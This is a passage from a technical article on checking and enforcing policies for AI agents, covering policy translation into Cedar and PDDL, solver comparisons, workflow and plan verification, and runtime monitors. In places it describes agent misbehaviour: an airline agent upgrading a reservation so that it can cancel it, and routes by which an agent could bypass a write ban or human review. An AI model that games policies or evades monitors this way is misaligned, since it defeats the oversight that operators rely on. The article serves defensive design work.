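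The language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions so that a planning program can work out what to do. Zuo and colleagues gave each model the actions and an English description of the starting situation and goal, for problems that involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Without any examples, GPT-4o wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after fine-tuning on such problems. To judge correctness, the researchers turned each file into a graph, filled in the facts that its goal left implicit, and tested whether renaming the objects made it identical to the reference. Many of the errors came from models that ignored the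 action definitions they were given and wrote for a different version of the puzzle, for instance by adding object types.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 mini on the same benchmark, Planetarium, and let it revise its answers after feedback. It got 26.7% right, or 41.7% with one worked example in the prompt. On a second benchmark with the same three kinds of puzzle, it got 84.2% right without an example. The wording of the descriptions probably explains much of the difference. Templates generate the second benchmark's descriptions from the reference files, so they state every fact, while some Planetarium descriptions say only, for example, that each stack should end up inverted.

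In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) found that all six models they tested scored above 92%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash best at 96%. The input was informal text written by video game testers, but the models had to translate only the goal. Puzzles with time and quantities were much harder for GPT-4.1 mini in tests by Rosa and colleagues, where it reproduced none of the reference files without an example and 6.7% with one. The comparison was strict, so some of the files that didn't match may still have been acceptable.

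These tests all used descriptions of a situation or a goal. A refund policy governs what an agent may do in situations its author never listed, so the percentages don't apply directly to policies. They do suggest that translations get worse as a text leaves more unsaid, and company policies leave a lot unsaid.

An engineer may also need a model of the systems behind the tools. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can write one in TLA+ from the existing code of eleven real systems. Each TLA+ model goes through up to four automatic tests. A parser checks the syntax, and TLC checks that the actions run without errors. Trace validation compares logged runs of the real program with the behaviours that the model allows. Finally, TLC checks invariants that the benchmark supplies. The language models of September 2025 did well on a spinlock, a simple lock of about 200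 lines of code in which a waiting thread keeps retrying. They did poorly on programs of 2,000 lines or more that implement Raft, a protocol for keeping several copies of data in agreement.

Trace validation works here because the program's actual behaviour is the standard. A refund policy has no such program, and the logs of past refunds may contain mistakes that the policy forbids.

### Letting a checker correct the model

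Two systems from 2026 put the language model in a loop with a checking program. Both write their policies in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids a kind of request, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any matching "permit" rule.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, first use the tool definitions to generate a schema, which lists the valid tools and fields. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts a policy from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any policy documents. A "hard critic" made of Cedar's tools rejects drafts with syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions or rules that can never apply, and returns the errors to Gemini 3 Pro for up to three more attempts. A "soft critic", made of two successive calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the draft means the same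 as the original text, and its feedback also goes back to Gemini 3 Pro.

Mondl and colleagues tried this on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with patient records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues checked recorded sessions of the agent against their generated policy and additional rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the earlier researchers' server code. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 89, and the rules blocked all 89 sessions.

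Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign of broad coverage, but a policy that forbade all changes would have scored the same. The agents may really have broken the rules, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't measure whether the rules were correct or whether an agent could still do its job under them.

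The soft critic is the only part of the loop that compares the policy with what the text means, and critics of this kind aren't very reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from their own soft critic, which used GPT-4.1 mini, by hand and found 13 correct. It had accepted 12 translations, 3 of which were unfaithful to the text, and rejected 12, 8 of which were faithful. Cheng and colleagues ruled out language models as judges in their benchmark for the same reason.

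*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) moves the judgement about meaning earlier, before any policy exists. Its example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members may download tracks, the producer "may also download any track", and nobody may download a track under embargo.

1. The language model proposes a vocabulary, one item at a time, and a reviewer approves or rejects each item. If "band member" is merely a label on a user's account, members of any band can download this album. If the album has a band and the band has a list of members, only the right people can. No later check can detect the wrong choice.
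2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. The producer's sentence adds a second way to get access, while the embargo restricts both ways. If the text doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer.
3. The model writes each condition as one short Cedar expression. The reviewer sees it in plain English next to the sentence it came from.
4. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into a floor, the requests that the policy must permit, and a ceiling, the requests that it may permit.

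Only then does the model write the policy itself, and it has to satisfy

$$\mathit{Floor} \subseteq \mathit{Permitted} \subseteq \mathit{Ceiling}$$

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates this condition into logic, and a solver checks it for every possible request. If the policy permits too much, the model gets an example of a wrongly permitted request and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy permits too little, the model gets an instruction to loosen it. The floor and ceiling stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by weakening them.

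Given the floor and ceiling, AutoCedar's loop found a passing policy for all 221 tasks in its benchmark, in fewer than three attempts on average. On a sample of 100 tasks, a single attempt from the schema and the prose passed 85, a loop with the checker's ordinary error messages passed 94, and the loop with directions passed all 100.

Working out the floor and ceiling from prose is the harder part. Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases, each with a reference policy, and compared AutoCedar with having a model write the policy directly, using GPT-6-Luna for both. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, while the directly written policy did so in 132. Three AutoCedar runs never finished. In the other 19 cases, the policy passed every check but was still wrong because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of those, the floor required the policy to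 permit something the reference denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error for an access rule.

Neither system handles the airline's cancellation rule by itself. Mondl and colleagues point out that Cedar keeps no state between requests, so other software has to record the check for flown flights and pass it to Cedar along with the cancellation request.

### Well formed, checked and still wrong

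In the album example, the model translated "the producer" as anyone whose account carries the label `isProducer`. The resulting policy lets the producer of any other album download these tracks, but it passed all seven of its checks because the floor and ceiling used the same interpretation.

A formal rule can also be wrong even when it matches the written one. The airline lets customers cancel any business-class reservation. In a run that He and colleagues describe, an agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. Their formula, as printed, requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class. An agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again, checking for flown flights and then cancelling. The written rule doesn't mention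 upgrades, so only the airline can say whether it meant to allow them.

Model checking doesn't help here because it takes the formula as given. The checker reports no violation, so people trust an unsafe system, which Dantas and colleagues describe as false assurance. There are several ways to test the formula itself.

The most direct is to show the owner of the rule some example traces and ask which ones the agent should be allowed to complete. This takes no knowledge of logic. For the flown-flight clause, with reservations R1 and R2, a set of examples might look like this:

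| Calls, in order | Formula | Likely answer from the airline |
|---|---|---|
| R1 checked, not flown; cancel R1 | allows | allow |
| R1 checked, flown; cancel R1 | blocks | block |
| R2 checked, not flown; cancel R1 | blocks | block |
| R1 checked, not flown; R1 checked again, flown; cancel R1 | allows | block |
| R1 checked, not flown; a day passes; cancel R1 | allows | depends on the timetable |

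The fourth row shows the mistake in the formula, and the fifth raises a question the policy's author may never have considered. Examples are the best way to catch a misunderstanding of what the owner wants, including the upgrade trick, but only if somebody thinks of the right example. People seem able to judge rules through concrete cases. Vatsa and colleagues asked 14 participants which of two policies handled particular requests better, and the participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers. They often justified the choice by pointing to a missing field or an overly broad permission in the other policy.

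To check whether the examples are thorough enough, the engineer can break the formula on purpose. Suppose the engineer deletes the condition that the check must concern the same reservation. The third row changes from "blocks" to "allows", so the examples test that condition. Without that row, no answer would change, which would show that a case was missing. Vatsa and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the embargo rule from the finished album policy. The compiler returned a request in which the producer, who isn't in the band, downloads a track under embargo, so the ceiling guards against that omission. Breaking the formula can reveal weak tests and conditions that have no effect, but it can't reveal a condition that nobody wrote.

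Two independent translations of a clause can reveal a translation error. Two people, or two different models, formalise the same clause, and the engineer uses a solver to find a case that the two versions treat differently. If one translator writes "some earlier check" and the other writes "the latest check", the solver returns something like the fourth row, without anyone having to think of it. For Cedar policies, the compiler can compare the two versions on all possible requests. For formulas over traces, a model checker can compare them on all traces up to some length. A second translation takes only a few hours per domain. This method catches slips and ambiguous wording, but it misses any error that both translators make. Two copies of the same language model probably share many errors, and two careful people could both overlook the upgrade trick because nothing in the sentence suggests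 it.

The engineer can test the formula on ordinary activity by replaying logs of past tool calls, reading the calls it would have blocked, and looking for known bad cases it would have allowed. This catches rules that are too strict and false assumptions about the data, such as a field that contains "Business" where the formula expects "business". Someone should check the logs for the 89 blocked sessions in the hospital experiment, because the agents may never have asked for confirmation, or the logs may have had no place to record it. Replay can't test the formula on events that have never happened or show what an agent would have done after a block.

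When one of these tests reveals a mistake, the engineer shouldn't have to review the whole policy again. AutoCedar records which conditions came from each sentence. If the musician decides that only this album's producer may download, the sentence about the producer goes back to the model and the vocabulary gains one field. The other conditions stay approved, and the compiler checks the new policy against the complete new floor and ceiling.

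## Checking policies and plans before the agent acts

When the musician decides that only this album's producer may download its tracks, the revised policy should shut out the producers of other albums and change nothing else. A logic solver can confirm this more reliably than a person can by eye, because it can compare the two versions on every possible request before the revision takes effect. Engineers can also check the agent's actions in advance if someone has written them down as a workflow or plan.

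### Comparing two policies

In Cedar, a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, regardless of their order, and Cedar denies every request that no rule covers. A forgotten `permit` rule therefore stops the agent from doing something useful, which people soon notice, while a forgotten `forbid` rule can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Here is a refund policy with three rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
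when { context.amount <= 500 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 2000 && context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.disputed };
```

The agent may refund up to $500 alone and up to $2,000 with a supervisor's approval, but nothing while the customer is disputing the charge with the bank. Suppose a language model tidies this policy. It deletes the `forbid` rule and adds `&& !context.disputed` to the first `permit` rule instead. With $a$ for the amount, $p$ for approved and $d$ for disputed, the two versions are

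$$\mathit{Old} = (a \le 500 \lor (a \le 2000 \land p)) \land \neg d$$

$$\mathit{New} = (a \le 500 \land \neg d) \lor (a \le 2000 \land p)$$

To find out whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not, the engineer has the solver look for values that satisfy

$$\mathit{New} \land \neg \mathit{Old}$$

If $d$ is false, *Old* and *New* reduce to the same condition, so there is no solution. If $d$ is true, *Old* is false and *New* reduces to $a \le 2000 \land p$. Any approved refund of up to $2,000 on a disputed charge is then a solution, and the solver returns one, such as a refund of $800. The two policies differ because the `forbid` rule restricted both `permit` rules, while the rewrite restricts only one.

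The opposite query, $\mathit{Old} \land \neg \mathit{New}$, has no solution, so the rewrite only loosened the policy. If the engineer adds `&& !context.disputed` to the second rule as well, neither query has a solution, so the two policies are equivalent. Solvers such as Z3 do this kind of case analysis automatically and combine it with arithmetic.

TLC starts in an initial state and follows steps, and it needs concrete numbers. The solver instead treats the amount as an unknown, so its answer covers every amount at once. But the query concerns a single request and contains no history. For the payment agent, a solver can prove that Rule 2 never permits a transfer that Rule 1 refuses, and it can return a case where they differ, with $4,000 pending and nothing settled. This query can't show that Rule 1 eventually lets $6,000 leave the account, because that takes six steps. The solver may also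 return a case that can't occur, such as one with $4,999 pending, which transfers of $2,000 never add up to.

Comparing the two versions also treats the old policy as correct. If neither version mentions disputed charges, the solver finds the two equivalent, and the company still refunds money that the bank may be about to return.

### Policy checkers for agents

In August 2026, Google released a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which engineers use to write conditions such as which programs may run on a company's servers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example much like the refund policy. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. An agent shortens the rule and drops a pair of parentheses. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier, which uses Z3, returns that case.

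Engineers can also state a property directly, without an old policy to compare against. In another of Google's examples, the engineer assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy denies it. The verifier finds a counterexample because the policy's first condition lets any privileged program into production before the approval rule applies. Like the "if A, then B" properties of the payment agent, this check passes vacuously if the assumptions contradict each other.

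Some policies call custom functions that the verifier can't interpret. If a possible violation depends on one, the verifier reports "inconclusive" and doesn't fail the automated build. Google says the verifier works this way so that every violation it reports is real. But a team that checks only whether the build passed may miss a possible violation that the verifier couldn't rule out.

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes. Its policies control which program may contact which destination, and with which method and path, as NVIDIA explains. A general question such as "is this policy safe?" has no formal meaning, so the developers had to choose narrower ones. Watson (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, settled on two:

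1. Can data leave the sandbox?
2. Can the agent write to a service even though the policy's author meant it only to read?

Watson removed four advisory checks in the same change, including one for overly permissive methods. A later version on GitHub, where Watson posts as zredlined (2026), includes Z3 and a test policy with both faults, which the prover detects.

The second question matters because an agent may have several routes to one service. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's supervisor, the software that checks outgoing requests, can allow reads and block writes through the same API, but only for the kinds of traffic it has been set up to inspect. If the agent can also reach the service through a protocol the supervisor can't inspect, it can get around the ban on writing.

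The answer to the first question will often be yes, since many agents need the internet. A reviewer then needs to know what a change to the policy adds. When OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose such a change, and a person decides whether to accept it. OpenShell's developers plan for the prover to compare the agent's authority before and after the proposal and list what is new, such as another destination or an action that uses stored credentials. The agent can't influence that list with a persuasive explanation. The developers also decided that the prover shouldn't rate severity, because the same request can be routine in one project and alarming in another. They have moved towards giving the prover questions with definite answers and leaving the judgement to the reviewer. That seems right, because the prover's main advantage is that arguments can't change its results.

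AWS goes further with Greenlight, which it released as a preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A reasoning program then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight denies access to any tool or network destination that nobody has approved.

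*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Permission to read customer records or to email outsiders can be harmless alone, but an agent with both can leak the records. The industry analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), describes a solver that checks every order in which an agent might call its tools, looking for one that breaks a rule. Rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. This search is closer to model checking than to the refund query, which looked at one request at a time.

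Dickson praises AWS for documenting what the results assume. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the consequences. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check applies only to the gateway the customer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different one. Some questions produce no answer. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight to check that their agents follow policy, so evidence from real use isn't available yet.

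### Searching a workflow graph

A policy leaves the order of work to the agent, but many developers fix the order themselves by laying out the agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human review, and each edge leads to a step that may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks such graphs before the agent runs. The program reads the graph from four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), so the developer doesn't have to write a separate model.

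Six Agentproof checks use only the graph's structure and labels. In one example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal. A developer adds a drafting step for normal messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those drafts are never sent. A test would reveal the error only if it included a normal message, whereas Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path to it. Other checks detect loops with no exit and graphs with no human review.

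Checking a rule about the order of steps takes more than knowing which steps an agent can reach. For example, a five-step email agent classifies a message and then either drafts a reply, which a person reviews before the agent sends it, or treats the message as urgent and sends a standard reply at once. The rule is that the agent must not send any reply without a review. Both paths reach the sending step, but only the first includes a review.

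Agentproof turns the rule into a small automaton, a machine that reads the steps one by one and remembers only what the rule needs. This one has three states. It starts in "waiting", a review moves it to "reviewed", and sending while it is still "waiting" moves it to "violated". Agentproof then searches pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state:

1. The search starts with (classify, waiting).
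2. From there it reaches (draft, waiting) and (urgent, waiting).
3. The draft leads to (review, reviewed), while the urgent branch leads to (send, violated).

The last pair gives the counterexample: classify, urgent, send. If the developer routes urgent messages through the review too, the search ends without reaching "violated". Five steps and three automaton states make at most 15 pairs, so the search finishes even if the workflow contains loops. The automaton distinguishes histories that the rule treats differently, as the variable `status` did for the payment agent.

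Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows. It found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% failed a policy requiring human review. All 15 ordering rules they wrote could be expressed in the program's rule language, which has seven forms, and checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The speed is believable because the search is simple. The percentages don't measure how often real workflows have these faults, since the researchers built the 18 workflows themselves to test detection, as they point out.

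The basic check for human review passes any graph that contains a review step, even if that step is on a branch that never leads to anything sensitive. A stricter version removes all review steps and checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If so, some path bypasses review. For LangGraph, the program partly relies on names to recognise human review, so a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically might count. The researchers also want the program to catch an attacker who adds a path around review to a shared workflow file, but they haven't tested it against anyone trying to deceive it.

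The search can also raise false alarms. The graph records that one step can follow another but not the exact condition under which it does, so the search may return a path that no real message could take. The developer then has to work out whether each alarm is real.

The graph is little use for checking an agent like Codex, whose model picks the tool in every round. It allows every order of tool calls, so every rule about order fails. More specific checks require a more specific description of the task, which the language model can write itself before it starts work.

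In VeriPlan, which Lee and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model produces a schedule and translates the user's constraints into temporal logic, and the model checker PRISM tests the schedule against them. According to He and colleagues, these plans are lists of steps without branches, and nothing enforces the constraints once execution begins. Such a list is enough for a fixed routine but not for a cancellation, where the right next step depends on what the agent finds in the reservation.

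### Verifying a plan with branches

Soteria, the system for which He and colleagues wrote the airline formulas, requires a plan that says what to do in each case. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a state machine like those in TLA+. Its states are stages of the work, its transitions are mostly tool calls, and guards determine which transition the agent can take. Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, and the airline allows this within 24 hours of booking if no flight has been flown. A language model might write this plan:

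```
lookup:  resv := get the reservation         then go to age
age:     hrs  := hours since the booking     then go to rules
rules:   if hrs <= 24                        go to cancel
         otherwise                           go to denied
cancel:  cancel the reservation              then go to done
```

The plan ends in either `done` or `denied`. It contains a mistake, because it never checks for flown flights.

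Soteria translates the plan into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. For each state $s$, Soteria builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything known about the plan's variables when execution reaches $s$. At `rules`, the formula contains what the two tools guarantee about their results. At `cancel`, it also contains $\mathit{hrs} \le 24$. Like the refund query, these formulas cover all values of `hrs`, so Soteria doesn't have to try them one by one. Soteria then makes three checks.

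It begins with the tool contracts. Each tool $a$ has a precondition $P_a$ on its arguments $\vec{v}$, and every call under a guard $g$ has to satisfy

$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(\vec{v})$$

For example, if a payment tool requires a positive amount, an earlier result or a guard in the plan must ensure that the amount is positive.

Next comes progress, which means that the plan can't get stuck. Some execution must be able to reach each state, so $\Sigma(s)$ has to be satisfiable, and at least one guard must hold whenever execution arrives:

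$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$$

The cancellation plan passes, but it would fail if its guards were $\mathit{hrs} < 24$ and $\mathit{hrs} > 24$, because the agent would have no next step for a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier. Requiring $\Sigma(s)$ to be satisfiable also catches contradictory tool contracts, which would make $\Sigma(s)$ false and every implication from it vacuously true. A plan can satisfy "progress" even when the customer's request is refused, because `denied` is also a proper ending.

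The remaining check is whether the plan follows the policy. For the proof, Soteria keeps a step counter and a log of the calls to each tool that a rule mentions. At each point where the plan can end, it asserts that these logs satisfy every rule. On the path to `done`, the logs contain a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the assertion for the flown-flight rule fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool and reports the failed rule to the planner.

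The plan needs both the missing call and a guard that allows the cancellation only if no flight has been flown. With the call alone, the assertion would still fail on the path where the tool returns "false".

Soteria also records which tool results went into each variable. This lets it check the airline's rule that a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation. If the plan sets the amount to a made-up constant, the record for that variable is empty and the check fails. But the record doesn't show whether the calculation was right. A plan that refunded twice the ticket price would satisfy this rule, because the doubled figure still depends on the lookup.

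To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The main plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and Soteria relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. Soteria could verify the resulting plan in 65 of 68 attempts to plan a turn of conversation, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

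The planner gets up to eight retries, each with an explanation of the last failure. If none produces a fully verified plan, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. In Soteria's normal mode, the agent doesn't have to follow the plan. Soteria shows it the remaining steps as a flowchart, and the agent can call other tools, for instance to look up a second reservation that the customer mentions. A monitor checks every call against the same formulas. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan, including harmless ones like that lookup.

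### What the plans added

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline benchmark, 114 from the retail benchmark and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and programming work. The agents used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, with low reasoning effort and one attempt at each task. Stronger models now exist and may need less help. They compared Soteria with agents that had no guardrail and with three other guardrails: NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check formal rules or contracts while the agent runs. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formula.

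With Soteria, no agent broke a formula on any benchmark. Its reported success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On average, Soteria succeeded on 46.9% of tasks and the best alternative on 27.5%. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a guardrail, this agent collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer over to a human in 23 tasks. The plan specified when to go ahead, so much of this gain came from completing more tasks rather than breaking fewer rules.

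On Toolathlon the picture is mixed. In numbers of tasks out of 43, the results were:

| Model | Completed without a guardrail | Completed without a guardrail and without a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks with Soteria, and its 4.7-point gain in success rate represents only two tasks. Both models have a higher success rate with Soteria only because a completed task doesn't count as a success if it involved a violation.

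Whether that is fair depends on the rules. Some of Toolathlon's formulas forbid real damage, such as deleting things in production. But agents most often broke the rules that require them to look at the workspace before writing a file and to read the file back afterwards. A file can be correct even if the agent never read it back. An employer who cares mostly about the finished file might prefer 13 completed tasks to 8, while one worried about deleted data would want the guardrail.

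Soteria's count of zero violations is mostly a consequence of its design. The monitor evaluates the same 98 formulas that the researchers use to count violations and blocks any call that would break one, so a forbidden call that got through would have indicated a fault in the monitor. The result is more informative for rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back, because the monitor can't force the agent to take that step. Even then, an agent can avoid violations by doing less. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 281 files without a guardrail and 62 with Soteria. The success rates are better evidence because doing nothing doesn't raise them.

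The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Verification added | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| Monitor added | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plans made surprisingly little difference by itself, evidently because the agents still departed from correct plans. Most of the improvement came with the monitor. The experiment didn't include the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plans contribute once a monitor is in place. The argument for including them is that a blocked agent recovers better when it can see a permitted route to its goal. That is plausible, particularly given how often Claude Opus 4.6 gave up on retail tasks, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

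Soteria's gain in success rate over AgentSpec on the airline tasks may be smaller than the main test suggested. In that test, Soteria scored 60% and AgentSpec 50%. The researchers also ran the tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4.

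Planning can also raise costs. In the airline tasks, where Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message, the average cost per task with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task was enough, the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Agentproof needs a fixed graph. Some frameworks let an agent add steps or other agents while it runs, and the program must then check the new graph because the earlier result no longer applies. Soteria needs a plan before the first tool call, accepts only plans without loops, and assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts. Dafny may also fail to finish a proof within the time limit.

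These conditions suit cancellations and refunds, where a company already has a procedure. They suit a programming agent less well. An agent debugging a failing test can't list its commands beforehand, because each one depends on the output of the last. It could write a plan to run a command, read the output and decide what to do next, repeated a fixed number of times. Soteria might verify the structure of that plan, but the plan wouldn't specify which commands the agent will run, and those commands could do harm. The engineer can check the policy on commands in advance, but a monitor then has to apply it to each command as the agent proposes it.

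## Enforcing the specification at each tool call

When an agent proposes a tool call, the monitor must allow or block it based on the record of the run so far, with no information about what the agent will propose next. Computer scientists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce under this restriction long before language models could call tools.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Alpern, studied the simplest kind of monitor in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). This monitor can only watch a run and stop it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

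A monitor should stop every run that would break the rule and leave all other runs alone. Suppose it stops a rule-breaking run after the first $i$ states. It would also stop every other run that starts with those states, because the runs are identical up to that point. If any of those runs would have kept the rule, the monitor would be wrong to stop it. So every possible continuation of those $i$ states must break the rule, which is Alpern and Schneider's condition for a safety property.

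Stopping the agent cannot enforce a liveness property, because any unfinished run could still go on to satisfy it. If the rule is that each customer eventually gets an answer, stopping the agent only ensures that customers still waiting never get one.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as the ban on misleading customers, because it can't detect violations from the tool calls alone.

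Later researchers also let monitors suppress an action and continue the run, or insert an action on the program's behalf. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton. Ligatti and colleagues, who developed this theory, required any such monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't interfere with a run that already obeys the rule. For example, a monitor that blocks every tool call is sound but not transparent.

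Monitors in agent systems mostly suppress actions. They block a call, return an error message and let the agent try something else. If they could also insert and delay actions, they could enforce some rules about what must happen later. For example, if an agent must read each file back after writing it, the monitor could do the reading itself when the agent tries to finish. If every payment needs a ledger entry, the monitor could hold the payment until the agent proposes the entry, then carry out both. The rule holds even if the agent never proposes the entry, because the payment is never made.

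Delaying a call works only when the agent can continue without the result. An agent that looks up an account balance needs the answer before it can choose its next step, so the monitor can't hold that call. Memory also limits delaying. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that an edit automaton with finitely many states can't enforce every rule that a finite automaton can check, because it may have to hold back any number of actions before it's clear whether to release them.

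### Events that a monitor can't prevent

A payment monitor can refuse the agent's request, but once the request reaches the bank, the monitor can't stop the bank from settling it. Ramadge and Wonham developed a theory for such situations in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can only observe. After each event, the supervisor updates which controllable events are disabled, but it never causes an event itself.

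Let $L$ be the set of all finite event sequences that the system could produce without a supervisor. Let $K$ be the sequences that keep the rule, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. For a safety property, every beginning of a sequence in $K$ is also in $K$. A supervisor can then allow exactly the sequences in $K$ if and only if $K$ isn't empty and satisfies the controllability condition:

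$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \;\subseteq\; K$$

Here $K\,\Sigma_u$ contains every sequence in $K$ extended by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires every such extension that can happen to still follow the rule.

The $5,000 cap fails this test. Suppose the agent has requested all three transfers of $2,000 and the bank has settled two. The cap still holds, so this sequence is in $K$. But the supervisor can't stop the bank from settling the third transfer, which would bring the total to $6,000. No supervisor can therefore allow exactly the runs that stay within the cap. To enforce the cap, it has to forbid some runs that might have stayed within it.

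Ramadge and Wonham showed that $K$ has a largest subset satisfying the condition. If two subsets satisfy it, so does their union, because an uncontrollable event can't take a sequence out of the subset that contains it. The union of all such subsets is therefore the largest. The supervisor that allows exactly this subset is the least restrictive one, since allowing anything more would let uncontrollable events break the rule.

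For a finite model, the engineer can find it by working backwards from the violation. Without a monitor, each of the three transfers is idle, pending or settled, so the model has 27 states.

1. Forbid the state in which all three transfers have settled.
2. Forbid the 3 states with two transfers settled and one pending, because the bank can move from them to the forbidden state.
3. Forbid the 3 states with one transfer settled and two pending, for the same reason.
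4. Forbid the state in which all three are pending.

After that, 19 states remain, and only a new request can lead from one of them to a forbidden state. The supervisor blocks exactly the requests that would do so. The 19 states are those TLC found under Rule 2, excluding the 12 in which the monitor had refused a transfer. So Rule 2 is the least restrictive supervisor for this model, and the monitor has to enforce the cap when the agent makes a request.

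This defines the "permissible action space" exactly, as the set of tool calls that the least restrictive supervisor allows in the current state. The set contains requests for either of the other two transfers when one is pending, but no requests when two are pending.

Which rule is the least restrictive supervisor depends on whether the bank can still settle a transfer that has been recorded as failed. If it can't, Rule 2 is stricter than necessary, and Rule 3, which stops counting failed transfers, is the least restrictive. If it can, the monitor has to count those transfers too, and Rule 2 is the least restrictive.

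Which events are controllable also depends on where the monitor runs. The monitor can stop an agent from sending an email, but not the recipient from forwarding it. Similarly, it may be unable to control what a program does once it runs, even if it can block the command that starts it. For each harm, the engineer should find the last event the monitor can prevent and apply the rule there.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the same idea to machine learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and its developers often can't predict what it will do. A shield is software that allows only actions from which the system can still be kept safe, whatever the environment does next. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Computing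 the shield requires a model of the environment but not of the learner, just as the payment specification needs no model of how the language model chooses its requests.

### Rules about earlier calls

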